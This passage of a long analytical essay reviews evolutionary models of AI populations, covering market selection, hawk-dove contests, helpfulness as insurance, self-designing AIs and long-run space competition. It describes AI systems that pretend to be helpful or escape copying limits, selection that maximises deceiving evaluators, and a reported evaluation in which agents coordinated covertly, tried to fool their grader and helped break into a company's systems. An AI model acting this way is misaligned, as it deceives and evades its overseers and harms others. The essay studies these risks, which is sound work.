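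Müller and his co-authors agree with Boudry and Friederich on the third condition as long as people control copying. They are closer to Hendrycks on the fifth condition, because they doubt that tests can catch every dangerous system.

Even the first condition is less secure than the table implies. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* treats every new model as more variation for selection to act on. *We're not on track to explore the whole design space* (2026), a LessWrong post, implies that the differences between models are small. It says ruthless agents would probably win a struggle among minds drawn at random from all possible designs, but that computing costs and the habit of building on earlier models confine developers to a tiny part of that range. If few systems in that part are strongly acquisitive, selection will have few to favor until redesign produces more.

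### Breeders who have to win customers

Domestication protects people only if breeders can keep choosing docile systems when their competitors don't. A dog breeder who prefers gentle dogs loses little if a neighbour breeds fierce ones, but a company that prefers restrained AI agents may lose its customers to competitors whose agents are less restrained.

Suppose ten equally large developers sell freight agents. Nine of them screen out acquisitive agents, and the cost of screening holds their growth to 2% a month. The tenth doesn't screen and grows by 5% a month. After a little over six years, it supplies more than half of all freight agents. Each developer freely chose the kind of agents it bred and got what it wanted, but competition between developers determined which kind became most common. If fines or distrustful customers reduce the tenth developer's monthly growth by more than three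 percentage points, screened agents gain market share instead.

Boudry and Friederich recognise the problem and offer two technologies as evidence that competition can favour safety. Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. An airline with a poor safety record risked its business, and the security failures behind the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Critics of nuclear power expected companies to cut corners as they raced to build cheap reactors, but nuclear power became one of the safest sources of energy per unit produced. Boudry also cites the analyst Will Rinehart's argument that pressure to release new AI models has given companies strong incentives to build better alignment tools, which help make systems do what people intend.

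Both historical cases depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. Airline passengers choose the airline and also die in its crashes, so careless airlines lose customers. When an acquisitive agent buys up scarce computing power, its owner may gain while other people are harmed, which leaves the owner no reason to switch to a less acquisitive one. Regulators imposed much of the safety in nuclear power, and some analysts think they went too far. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that AI has many more uses, so regulators can't list the ways it could fail as they can for a reactor, and that its developers understand its inner workings less well. They still see no reason why either difference should favour selfishness.

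Evidence from ordinary firms suggests that breeders have some room to choose. In the manufacturing industries that Dosi and colleagues studied, better firms displaced worse ones only to a small extent. Firms with a handicap can evidently survive for years, and Alchian's point that a firm needs only positive profits to survive applies to careful AI developers too. But a developer that depends on investors to pay for its next model may have much less room than a profitable manufacturer. It might also copy a careless rival long before it runs out of money.

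Even a breeder who can choose freely may spread a trait unintentionally. Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which breeders pursue a trait deliberately, from unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals and change the breed without meaning to. A company that keeps the agents with the highest revenue each month, without checking how they earned it, is selecting unconsciously. If the high earners include agents that hoard resources, hoarding will spread even if nobody at the company wanted it. Boudry argues that when companies breed systems for profit, any harm comes from human intentions, as with addictive cigarettes. That may settle who is to blame, but it doesn't stop the trait from spreading.

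Boudry also expects many different human selectors to push AI systems in many directions, as thousands of breeders did with dogs. That would happen if the selectors wanted different things, but hobbyists, advertisers and shipping firms may all prefer the agent that makes them more money, even if they disagree about almost everything else.

A recent experiment shows that selection can produce results very different from anything a selector asked for. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put agents that answered arithmetic questions into a market that charged them for the length of their output and paid the same for wrong answers as for right ones. No agent knew these rules. The market filled with terse agents that were usually wrong, because agents that wrote out less of their working made more mistakes. Pilgrim and colleagues compare the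 outcome to the selfishness Hendrycks describes, but no agent was pursuing its own interest. The experiment is therefore an example of harmful evolution without selfishness. Among the scholars they list as having warned about uncontrolled AI evolution are Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao, whose 2026 paper in *Philosophy of Science* is titled *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*. The winning agents were not expansionist either, so a market that selects harmful traits may still not select for acquisition.

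AI systems may also breed their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best, which differs from both human breeding and blind natural selection. Boudry and Friederich expect very capable systems to direct their own evolution in a similar way, and take this as a reason to think natural selection will matter less. In the model, however, agents that evaluate their variants against the wrong target reach the wrong behaviour faster when they generate more variants, while their measured performance keeps improving. Selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the population, but this may take a long time. An agent that evaluated its successors by the resources they gained would be deliberately breeding them for expansion.

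### How to tell when breeding has ended

The line between a breeder and an ecosystem is hard to enforce unless somebody can tell which side a system is on. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter in PNAS, propose that developers assess five properties:

- whether a system can copy itself or start new instances;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions;
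- whether it has ways to vary, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models;
- whether rewards, user engagement, sales or the evasion of controls affect which versions last;
- whether it can reach the outside world, for example through a browser or rented computers.

They would forbid agents from renting cloud computing or deploying themselves without supervision, and require tests to check that a system still accepts shutdown in unfamiliar conditions.

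The first four properties are close to Lewontin's principles, so the assessment could show that a system is able to evolve. It couldn't show that evolution would make the system expansionist, because it doesn't cover whether a system benefits from taking resources or whether anybody punishes it for doing so. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but none of those they list is a number. Two are bans, and the rest are required safeguards such as sandboxes and independent logs. One simple measure would be the share of new copies that no person approved. In a pure breeder scenario this share is zero, and a steady rise would show that people were losing control of reproduction.

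Their most useful proposal may be that developers of high-impact agents keep lineage records showing which prompts, memories, tools and models each version inherited. If developers also recorded how many copies each version had and how much it spent on acquiring resources, an auditor could calculate both terms of the Price equation. A positive selection term would be an early warning that acquisitive versions were spreading, even while retraining kept average spending on resources flat.

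## What formal models predict for populations of AI systems

An auditor could use lineage records to see which agents have been spreading, but not to predict which would spread if the prizes or penalties changed. That prediction requires a model with explicit assumptions about what happens when agents compete, fail or design their successors. The simplest useful model comes from biology and has only two kinds of agent.

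### Fighting over a prize

John Maynard Smith and George Price published the hawk-dove game in 1973 to explain why animals that could kill each other usually only threaten each other. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002), two animals compete for a resource worth V. A hawk attacks and fights until it is injured or its opponent backs down. A dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of an injury that reduces its payoff by C. When two doves meet, they share the resource.

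These rules can also describe two agents that want the same block of computing time. Here the hawks are grabbers and the doves are sharers. The prize is worth 4, and losing a fight subtracts 10 from the loser's payoff.

| | Meets a grabber | Meets a sharer |
|---|---|---|
| A grabber gets | −3 | 4 |
| A sharer gets | 0 | 2 |

A grabber that meets another grabber earns −3 on average, because it is equally likely to win 4 or lose 10. If a fraction x of the population are grabbers and agents meet at random, a grabber earns an average of −3x + 4(1 − x), or 4 − 7x, and a sharer earns 2(1 − x), or 2 − 2x. The two are equal when x is 0.4. Grabbers earn more than sharers below that level and less above it, because they meet each other more often as x rises. *Modelling cultural evolution* (2026), a review, gives the usual rule that x changes at a rate of x(1 − x) times the difference between grabbers'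 and sharers' earnings. Any population that starts with some of each therefore moves to 40% grabbers and stays there.

For any prize V and cost C, a grabber's advantage over a sharer is (V − Cx)/2, where x is the fraction of the population that grabs. The advantage disappears when x = V/C, which *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games* (2026) gives as the only stable state. But x can't exceed 1, so if V is greater than C, the advantage never disappears and grabbers take over completely. With a prize of 12 and a cost of 10, each grabber then earns 1 per contest, compared with 6 for each member of a population of sharers.

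The fourth of the five conditions, that taking resources benefits the taker, therefore depends on how many others are already taking them. Acquisitive agents that spread quickly at first may level off as a minority instead of taking over. Takeover may be more likely with software, though, because losing does less harm. An injured animal can die, while an agent that loses a bidding war has wasted some money and computing time, and its owner can restart it the next day.

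An outside penalty can make up for this. If a regulator fines every grab by an amount F, the grabber's advantage falls to (V − Cx)/2 − F. In the first example, a fine of 1 cuts the grabbers' share of the population from 40% to 20%, and a fine of 2 eliminates them. A fine of half the prize always eliminates grabbers, however little harm fights do, because their advantage before the fine is never larger than that.

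Respect for ownership can also prevent fights. Maynard Smith (1989), in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, recalled the finding that if two animals can tell which of them arrived first, a population can settle contests on that basis without fighting. Suppose every agent fights for what it already holds and otherwise gives way, and each is the holder half the time. Suppose also that each side is equally likely to win a fight, and the loser loses 10. If the prize is worth 4, each agent gains 2 per contest on average. A grabber that always fights would gain 4 against latecomers but lose 3 on average against holders, so it would average only 0.5 and fail to spread. If the prize were worth 12, the grabber would average 6.5 against everyone else's 6, and the convention would break down. Server leases and account records could give AI agents a similar convention, but in this model it would hold only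 while the loss from a lost fight exceeds the value of the prize.

Random meetings are a poor assumption for AI systems, many of which are copies of one another. If a fifth of each agent's contests are with its own type, grabbers hurt each other more often, and their share settles at 15% instead of 40%. The 40% is also ambiguous. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) recognised in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* that a mixed outcome can mean that some individuals always fight or that every individual sometimes does. A regulator looking for acquisitive agents to shut down would find them in the first case, but in the second every agent would be the same kind, grabbing in four contests out of ten.

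Resources in the game are only prizes in separate disputes. Winning doesn't make an agent stronger in the next contest, and no agent seeks more contests. Agents also can't negotiate, form alliances or remember who cheated them. The game therefore predicts when aggression over resources will spread, and such aggression is a narrower trait than a disposition to acquire more of them.

### When all the copies fail together

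Ten thousand agents that run on one model can all fail on the same day because of a flaw in the model, a power cut or a court order. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Lo and Zhao, starts from this risk. A large lineage would grow at its average rate if bad luck affected each copy independently. When bad luck affects all the copies at once, the growth factors of good and bad rounds multiply, so long-run growth depends on the average of their logarithms.

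Suppose that a bold lineage puts everything into expansion. It multiplies by 1.5 nine times in ten and by 0.02 otherwise, so its average growth factor is 1.352. A steady lineage multiplies by 1.05 every time. The average logarithms rank them the other way round:

bold: 0.9 × ln 1.5 + 0.1 × ln 0.02 = 0.365 − 0.391 = −0.026

steady: ln 1.05 = 0.049

After 100 rounds with the expected ten failures, the bold lineage has shrunk to about 7% of its original size, while the steady one has grown 131-fold. The bold lineage's average size across all possible histories is extremely large, but most of that average comes from the roughly 1 in 38,000 histories in which it never fails. In nearly every other history, it eventually dies out.

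The bold lineage's disadvantage depends heavily on how many of its copies survive a failure. If it kept 5% instead of 2%, its average logarithm would be 0.065 and it would outgrow the steady lineage. A few backups on someone else's servers could make that difference. Shared risk therefore works against reckless expansion but favors lineages that acquire enough spare capacity to survive a disaster.

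Differences in behavior among its copies can also protect a lineage from dying out. In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) model an environment that rewards finishing the task in 80% of rounds and following a rule of conduct in the other 20%. Only rewarded copies reproduce, so a lineage whose copies all do the task dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The fastest-growing lineage has 80% of its copies do the task and 20% follow the rule, although a single copy is then rewarded only 68% of the time, compared with 80% if it always did the task.

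The same arithmetic applies to acquisition. If grabbing resources were rewarded in one round out of five and restraint in the rest, the fastest-growing lineage would have a fifth of its copies grab. An acquisitive minority could then persist indefinitely even in an environment that usually rewards restraint. Brennan and colleagues note that these exact proportions require all-or-nothing rewards that are the same for every copy making the same choice. With milder rewards, the best mixture changes.

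### Helping people as insurance

The main model in Lo and Zhao asks whether selection could favour AI systems that help people. An instance, meaning a fixed amount of computing power that runs the model, can spend a share c of its resources on a service to people. Otherwise it is "self-directed" and spends everything on its own replication, much like the acquisitive freight agents. In each round there is a probability p of a shock that hits the whole lineage. People then restore helpful instances with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s, so s measures how well they tell the two apart. Finally, h is the lineage's ability to restore itself, relative to people's ability to restore it. If people give no rewards between shocks and s is above one half, the lineage grows fastest when the share of its instances that help is

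p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + h)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and one if it is greater than one.

Suppose the risk of a shock is 2% and a service uses 10% of an instance's resources. If people judge perfectly and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours a helpful share of 20%. The share falls to about 15% if people judge with 95% accuracy, and to zero at 85%. It also falls as the lineage becomes better at restoring itself, and reaches zero once the lineage can do this about a fifth as well as people can, however accurately people judge.

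In this model, a lineage gains no advantage from helping people in general. If helpful systems make people richer and better at repairing AI systems, self-directed lineages benefit just as much without giving up anything to help. Helpfulness survives only if people direct their support to the systems that helped them. Rewards in normal times can promote helpfulness much more than rescue after disasters can. If the extra reward for a helpful instance makes up for what it gives up by helping, selection favours a lineage in which every instance helps. That case may be the closest to today's market, since AI companies earn much of their revenue from customers who pay for a service.

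Lo and Zhao then prove that success can undermine the arrangement. A lineage may need fewer resources to maintain its own backups than to earn rescue by helping, and once that happens, selection abruptly switches from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-backup. Growth can have the same result without any new technology. If people's capacity for repairs is fixed, each instance gets less of it as AI systems multiply, and helpfulness eventually disappears for good if self-directed lineages can grow unaided. People may also stop checking which systems deserve support. Checking takes effort from the person who does it, while everybody shares the benefit, so in the model people who check become rarer unless they gain enough from it themselves.

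Even if some helpfulness survives, it may be too little to keep the human population growing. In the model, helpful instances also raise human population growth and self-directed ones lower it, and both effects strengthen as the ratio of AI systems to people rises. If AI can outgrow humanity without human support, both populations keep growing only when the helpful share stays above a threshold. With no limit on AI's influence, the threshold is the harm from a self-directed instance divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit from a helpful one. If the harm and benefit are equal, the threshold is half of all instances. Below the threshold, the human population shrinks toward zero.

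An AI population that can't restore itself depends on people for repairs. As people decline, they can make fewer repairs, so each shock destroys more of the AI population until its influence fades and people recover. An AI system's independence may therefore matter more for human survival than how helpful it is.

To test how demanding the threshold is, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of values for the shock risk, how much an instance gives up by helping, people's accuracy and the threshold itself. The helpful share reached the threshold in 2.4% of them. Adding rewards worth a fifth of an instance's normal yield raised this to 36.4%, and widening or shifting all four ranges in a favourable direction, without rewards, raised it to 99.7%. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities of human survival. They also assume that self-directed systems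 are harmful. A lineage that put all its income into new servers would be expansionist but wouldn't necessarily reduce the human population.

### Penalties that select for pretence

People can also restrict the copying of systems they judge to be self-directed. Lo and Zhao compare four types of system under such a rule. The self-directed type accepts the restriction. The compliant type loses 10% of its growth by helping people, the pretender loses 15% by making itself look helpful, and the escaper loses 20% by copying itself where people have no control. People misjudge the first two types 10% of the time. The table gives each type's growth relative to that of an unrestricted self-directed system.

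| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Pretender | Escaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 |

Compliance wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. If the penalty is lighter, self-direction is still advantageous. If it is heavier, pretenders do best, because people sometimes punish compliant systems by mistake but never catch a pretender. If people misjudged only 5% of systems, the upper limit would disappear, and compliance would win even under a total ban on systems judged self-directed.

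Compliance can also fade once the controls end. In the paper, one human generation spans 25 to 120 AI generations, or cycles of training and deployment. If it spans 50, serving people takes 5% of an instance's resources, and people no longer favour helpful systems, the ratio of fully helpful lineages to self-directed ones falls to about 8% of its starting value in one human generation. The change can be much slower if people keep rewarding some help. In simulations that started just after controls ended, populations typically took 12 to 45 human generations to approach the mixture that selection favoured.

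Lineages in this model acquire only by reinvesting, never by taking from each other, so the model has no equivalent of the grabber's fight. They also don't anticipate how people will respond or try to influence the institutions that judge them. Most of the results assume that instances of one lineage act independently. If they all act alike, a lineage can no longer hedge by mixing behaviours, and selection favours either full helpfulness or none. Helpfulness is then harder to sustain, because a lineage needs less ability to restore itself before selection stops favouring helpfulness.

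### Systems that design their successors

In both of these models, selection acts on behaviours that pass unchanged from one generation to the next. Harris drops this assumption in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*. He arranges all possible programs in a branching tree, where each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors. A program's fitness is the amount of computing power that people choose to give its successors. A lineage never returns to an earlier point on the tree, whereas a mutation in DNA can reverse.

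A program's own fitness is a poor guide to its long-run success. Suppose that program A has a fitness of 3 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. After one generation, A's lineage has size 3 and B's has size 2, but after ten generations A's is still 3 and B's is 1,024. Harris measures this difference with a "lineage exponent", the long-run growth factor per generation of everything descended from a program. If Z(s) is the total size of the lineage after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

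A lineage whose exponent is lower than the whole population's eventually shrinks to a negligible share, however well it does at first. A program's descendants can't have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its exponent already accounts for its most successful branch. An acquisitive program that designs unsuccessful successors will therefore lose to a modest one that designs successful ones.

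Harris shows that average fitness need not rise over time. If a developer always runs the single successor that the current program proposes, there are never two programs to choose between. Selection then has no effect, and each program can be less fit than the last until fitness reaches zero. In terms of the Price equation, all the change in fitness comes from redesign.

If every program has at least some fixed chance, η, of designing a successor no less fit than itself, long-run growth per generation can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness may fluctuate forever. A stronger condition, which Harris calls η-locking, requires every program to have at least that chance of producing a locked copy, which from then on only reproduces itself exactly. With η-locking and an upper limit on fitness, average fitness approaches the highest reachable value, and almost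 all running programs end up with fitness close to it.

The proof compares the growth rates of programs that keep redesigning themselves and locked copies. The redesigners lose at least a fraction η of their successors to locked copies in every generation, so they can grow at no more than 1 − η times the maximum rate. A locked copy of a nearly perfect program loses none and grows at almost the maximum rate. If η is 1%, locked copies of the best programs grow about 1% faster per generation than the redesigners, and the ratio of locked copies to redesigners increases without limit.

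This guarantee fails if fitness has no upper limit. A new program may be so successful that it vastly outnumbers all earlier programs, even though most of its successors are useless. A large share of the population can then repeatedly have very low fitness while the average reaches new highs.

### Why controlling fitness is not enough

People set the fitness function in this model, but they may still not get the systems they want. They can only choose among the successors that programs design, and a choice that looks best now may lead to a worse lineage later. They also have to base fitness on something they can measure, which may differ from what they value.

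Harris applies this to deception. Suppose an evaluator's score is the sum of up to 5 points for real capability and up to 2 points for misleading the evaluator, and the two traits evolve independently. A program reaches the highest possible total of 7 only if both traits are at their maximum. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, the population approaches that total, so capability and deception both approach their maxima.

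The theorem applies only if deception raises a system's score on balance, which depends on how good the evaluators are. It therefore doesn't settle the dispute between Boudry and Müller's team over whether developers will catch enough deception to make it a disadvantage.

Harris suggests allocating computing power by automatic, objective tests. That would remove the reward for deceiving people, though systems could still find ways to score well without doing the job. In the simulated market that Pilgrim and colleagues built, payment was automatic, and agents that were usually wrong took over anyway. Even if fitness perfectly matched average usefulness, a population in which almost every program is excellent might still be unsafe if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

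As Harris acknowledges, programs in the model can't communicate, form coalitions, respond to what people and other programs do, or combine code from different lineages. The last omission matters because AI developers constantly borrow from each other. Some AI agents also already communicate and act together. Brennan and colleagues describe an evaluation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents used a software registry they could all reach as a message board. About 700 of them later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and much of the agents' activity aimed to understand or fool the program that graded them. If agents can cooperate to pass a test, one program's score depends on which others are running, whereas the tree model assigns each program a fixed fitness.

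The model also leaves out resource acquisition, because its programs receive computing power from people and never obtain it themselves. The deception theorem suggests that if developers rewarded revenue, and buying extra servers raised revenue, acquisition would contribute to fitness just as deception does, and selection would push it to its maximum. But this assumes that acquisition doesn't reduce capability, and in practice it often would. The model would not cover a program that earned its own money and rented its own servers, since people would no longer decide how many successors it had.

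## What long-run competition would reward if nobody chose the winners

If most AI systems earned their own money and rented their own servers, they would be in the ecosystem scenario, where nobody chooses which of them spread. Arguments about where that would lead are conceptual, since nobody can observe the outcome. Several use space settlement as an example, because great distances would make it hard for any authority to intervene and the competition could last for millions of years.

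### The race to the frontier

The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled colonists who spread from star to star by launching probes he called seeds. Whoever reaches a star first keeps it, builds up resources there and launches more seeds. Colonies differ in what they want, and no authority controls them. Hanson argued that one can still predict how colonists at the frontier will eventually behave, because they will be descended from those who moved fastest.

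Suppose a colony launches N seeds, and on average one in every A survives the trip. A lineage can stay at the front only if N/A is at least 1. Of the strategies that meet this condition, the one with the highest average speed, x/T, wins, where x is the distance between stops and T is the time from one landing to the next, including the time spent building seeds. At that maximum, N/A is exactly 1, because if two seeds per colony survived, a lineage could launch fewer seeds sooner and pull ahead. A frontier colony therefore puts its resources into a huge number of seeds, of which only one, on average, founds a new colony.

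Tougher seeds can be worth building even if they use far more resources. If the danger is the same all along the route and one seed in a trillion survives, a seed that can penetrate twice as far has a one-in-a-million chance, so it is worth building even if it uses nearly a million times the resources. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson described the selection effect more simply, writing that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to multiply end up outnumbered.

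Hanson did not estimate how much of the universe such a race would burn, though the title of his 1998 paper suggests it would be most of it. His model allows for large regions behind the frontier with plenty of unused resources, because stragglers hurry to catch up instead of staying to exploit them. Extra fuel also adds little speed near the speed of light. Going from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about three and a half times as much energy and adds less than 1% more speed.

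Selection also needs many generations. *Space races*, a paper on fast settlement of the universe, points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, so there are many generations between the first colony and the last. If probes could travel much farther in one trip, there would be few generations in which the first colonists' aims could change. Hanson (2008) also says that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

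### Minds that drop whatever doesn't pay

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied similar reasoning to minds. He imagined people who have copied their brains into software and can duplicate themselves at will. Such a person might stop doing arithmetic and buy it from a specialised program, then do the same with language, and finally hire a program to make their decisions. Those who kept doing these things themselves might enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but they would be less efficient and would lose ground. The result might eventually be a rich, complex economy with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers are still conscious but do only repetitive work.

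Bostrom calls agents that still spend resources on things like friendship, art and play "eudaemonic". They might lose everything to rivals that care only about spreading, or they might keep what they have but grow more slowly. Suppose the two kinds start with equal wealth, and the wealth of eudaemonic agents grows by 2% a year while that of their rivals grows by 3%. After 500 years the eudaemonic agents are almost 20,000 times richer than at the start, but they own less than 1% of the combined wealth. Bostrom considers even this a disaster, because the rest could have gone to better purposes.

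People today have far fewer descendants than they could. A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, and hardly anyone does. Bostrom argues that human preferences evolved in different conditions and have not had time to adapt. Software that can copy itself in minutes would adapt much faster. Art and humour might survive as signals of ability that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail, but Bostrom doubts it because an auditor could inspect a program's abilities directly.

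A government could protect eudaemonic agents by taxing their rivals. But if this made its territory less productive, selection would act between territories and favour those without the tax. Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton", a world order with one independent decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He saw no strong reason to believe either that competition would destroy what people value or that it wouldn't.

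### Expanding now and spending later

The eudaemonic agents in this argument fall behind because they use resources on what they value while they are still expanding. In 2012 Carl Shulman argued that they could wait. He compared a civilisation that wants to create happy lives with the Locusts, who want only to colonise as fast as possible. The first civilisation could expand at nearly full speed until it had claimed the most distant galaxies within reach, and only then start creating happy lives. Its probes would need a few extra instructions, which Shulman thought might slow them by one part in a trillion. Over ten billion light years they would fall behind by a hundredth of a light year, much less than the effect of chance events such as collisions with dust. The handicap could not build up forever, because the expansion of the universe limits how many galaxies can be reached.

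*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Paul Christiano, 2019) stated a more general version: whatever strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of flexible influence (influence useful for many purposes). For example, if people hold 99% of all resources, they can divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the rival that holds the last 1%. If each group copies the rival's strategy, together they should end up with about 99% of the influence. The name comes from a similar argument in mathematics, which shows that the second player in certain games cannot have a winning strategy because the first player could use it too.

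This argument separates expansionist behaviour from wanting expansion for its own sake, as a final goal. An agent that wants to write poetry and an agent that wants only territory may behave identically for a billion years. If both expand equally fast, fitness does not vary with their final goals, so the selection term of the Price equation is zero for those goals and the mix of goals stays the same. Competition still removes agents that use their resources early. The remaining agents would all have expansionist dispositions, because they would keep acquiring far more than they needed at the time. Strategy-stealing therefore gives some reason to think good values can survive, but it doesn't cast doubt on the claim that competition selects for acquisition.

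The plan also depends on people being patient, and in comments on Christiano's post, the cryptographer Wei Dai objected that many care mainly about the near future. Christiano had treated this as a one-time advantage for AI systems that care more about the long term, but Dai replied that even one such loss could eliminate much of the future's value. Dai also doubted that an AI that defers to its users could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. Christiano answered that users could want their AI to acquire flexible influence for them without understanding each step. He acknowledged another weakness, which is that people may hand their resources to AI systems with other goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

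### Rivals that nobody can bargain with

In a talk in San Francisco in July 2025, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguished two problems that people often treat as one. Some competition is wasteful for everybody, as in an arms race that both sides would like to end. In other cases, one side has an advantage that the other cannot copy without giving up what it cares about. Agreements can in principle solve the first problem, but they may do nothing about the second.

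In a simple contest, two civilisations each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second galaxy of the same size. Each can burn some of its own resources to claim part of the second galaxy, which they divide in proportion to what each burns. If both want to keep as much as possible for later use, each burns half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly, and each ends up with three-quarters of a galaxy. If they had agreed to split it without a race, each would have had a whole galaxy's worth, so both have reason to look for an enforceable agreement.

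Now suppose one of them is what Carlsmith calls "locust-like" and wants only to grow and consume. It burns everything it has, and the other does best by burning about 0.21 of a galaxy. That wins the other only 29% of the new galaxy and leaves it with about 0.59 of a galaxy in total. A locust that was indifferent to waste might accept 71% of the new galaxy without a race, which would save the resources burned in racing but still leave the other with only 29%. Carlsmith's locusts value the burning itself, so the other has nothing to offer them in exchange for not racing.

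He also listed other ways in which strategy-stealing could fail. Only some of them would favour agents that want expansion for its own sake.

| Advantage a rival might have | Example | Favours expansion as a final goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to burn resources | Uses up a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner | Yes |
| Indifference to successors' values | Copies itself without checking that the copies share its aims | Yes, if it wants only powerful successors |
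| No moral constraints | Lies or steals when this pays | No |
| Indifference to harm along the way | Uses tyranny or suffering to win | No |
| Nothing fragile to protect | Does not have to keep biological humans safe | No |
| More persuasive values | Converts other agents more easily | Only if such values persuade best |
| Less reflection or caution | Acts while others are still deliberating | No |

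An agent that wants to make paperclips could have most of these advantages. Kind or careful agents might therefore lose to competitors that don't want growth for its own sake.

The second row may be the most important, because any lineage that lasts has to create successors. An agent that wants its successors to write poetry must check that they still want to, while one that wants them only to be powerful can experiment freely. Shulman argued that computers can prevent unwanted changes by comparing redundant copies and correcting errors. Bostrom agreed that this could nearly eliminate random copying errors, but said that learning, growth and new combinations of components could still change what an agent wants. Today's developers keep building new models as well as copying existing ones, so Bostrom's description seems closer to how AI systems change.

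An audience member objected that some of these asymmetries could as easily hurt bad agents as good ones. Carlsmith partly agreed. His argument lets him pick the most dangerous rival from all possible value systems, and real competition might never produce it. But he also thinks agents that begin to value power or resources for their own sake may gain an advantage, which would gradually push a population toward those values.

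His remedy is to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing too powerful, possibly by limiting reproduction or space settlement. But he worries that an authority able to enforce it could become totalitarian or end all experimentation. He also doubts that a world of locusts would be mindless, since they would have to build spaceships and outwit one another. Whether they would be conscious is an open question.

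### Three ways out of an unchosen future

Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, uses the term "evolutionary future" for a world that competition pushes in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a world need not be bad. His historical example is the spread of farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than foragers could, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease than foragers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it was not really a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

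Farming spread without any farmer needing to want to expand. A village that grew grain only to feed its children ended up with more children, who then needed land. Competition rewarded a method of producing food, and that method led to growth.

Assadi describes three possible escapes. A world government could ban practices that bring a competitive advantage but that almost nobody wants. Separate powers could coordinate closely enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each group could live as it liked without fear of its neighbours. He uses these to set a minimum for the probability of an evolutionary future:

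P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

Someone who puts these at 70%, 60% and 50% should give an evolutionary future a probability of at least 21%. This figure is a minimum because a world government might exist and still fail to control competition. To get below 1%, they would have to be confident in at least one of the escapes, or fairly confident in all three. For example, 20% for each factor gives 0.8%. The calculation leaves out the chance that humanity goes extinct or AI systems seize power first. Including that chance would lower the result.

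The bound also assumes that competition always prevails if all three escapes fail. Some present-day practices might suggest otherwise. Many countries, for example, restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although Assadi thinks this puts them at an economic disadvantage. He answers that technology has recently changed what is advantageous too fast for selection to remove such practices. If technological progress eventually slows, selection will have more time to remove them. People today are also much richer than they need to be to survive, which might not last if populations grow to the limit of their resources.

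Coordination does not always need a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey numbered their fishing spots, drew lots for them and moved along by one each day, with no outside authority to enforce the rules. AI systems might coordinate even better if they could inspect one another's code or build machines together to enforce a treaty. Assadi is not convinced, and cites a 2015 contest to write harmful programs that look innocent to expert readers. Entrants wrote programs to check whether the objects a country gave up for dismantling were nuclear weapons. The winning program could approve an object that contained hardly any fissile material, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons it had kept.

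### Whether space favours defence

Defence dominance, where defending is easier than attacking, made conquest unprofitable for some historical states. In space, it could determine whether strategy-stealing works at all. A patient agent must eventually stop expanding and use what it has gained. If rivals could then conquer it easily, it would have to keep arming indefinitely and might never get to use its gains. If a small defensive force is enough, it can safely turn to other goals. Foragers on the Andaman Islands had this kind of security before farmers had ships that could reach them.

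Carlsmith said in his talk that people often tell him war in space favours defence, and that their confidence surprises him. One commenter on the published talk put the chance at about 80%, reasoning that everything in space is far away and takes a lot of resources to reach quickly, so whoever arrives first can hold a star system with a small part of its resources unless an attacker uses far more. On this view, letting locusts compete freely would lose perhaps 20% of the future's expected value, much less than Carlsmith's argument might suggest.

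The same commenter gave reasons to doubt that defence would dominate. The most efficient structures in space might be too large to dodge an incoming weapon, which would make them hard to defend. An attacker might also be able to set off a chain reaction, such as making a star explode. The most extreme case is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state that would spread outward and destroy everything in its path. The commenter thought there was roughly a 40% chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger it. Another reader asked how anyone could believe this and still expect defence to dominate. The commenter answered that vacuum decay should be considered separately because it wins nobody any territory.

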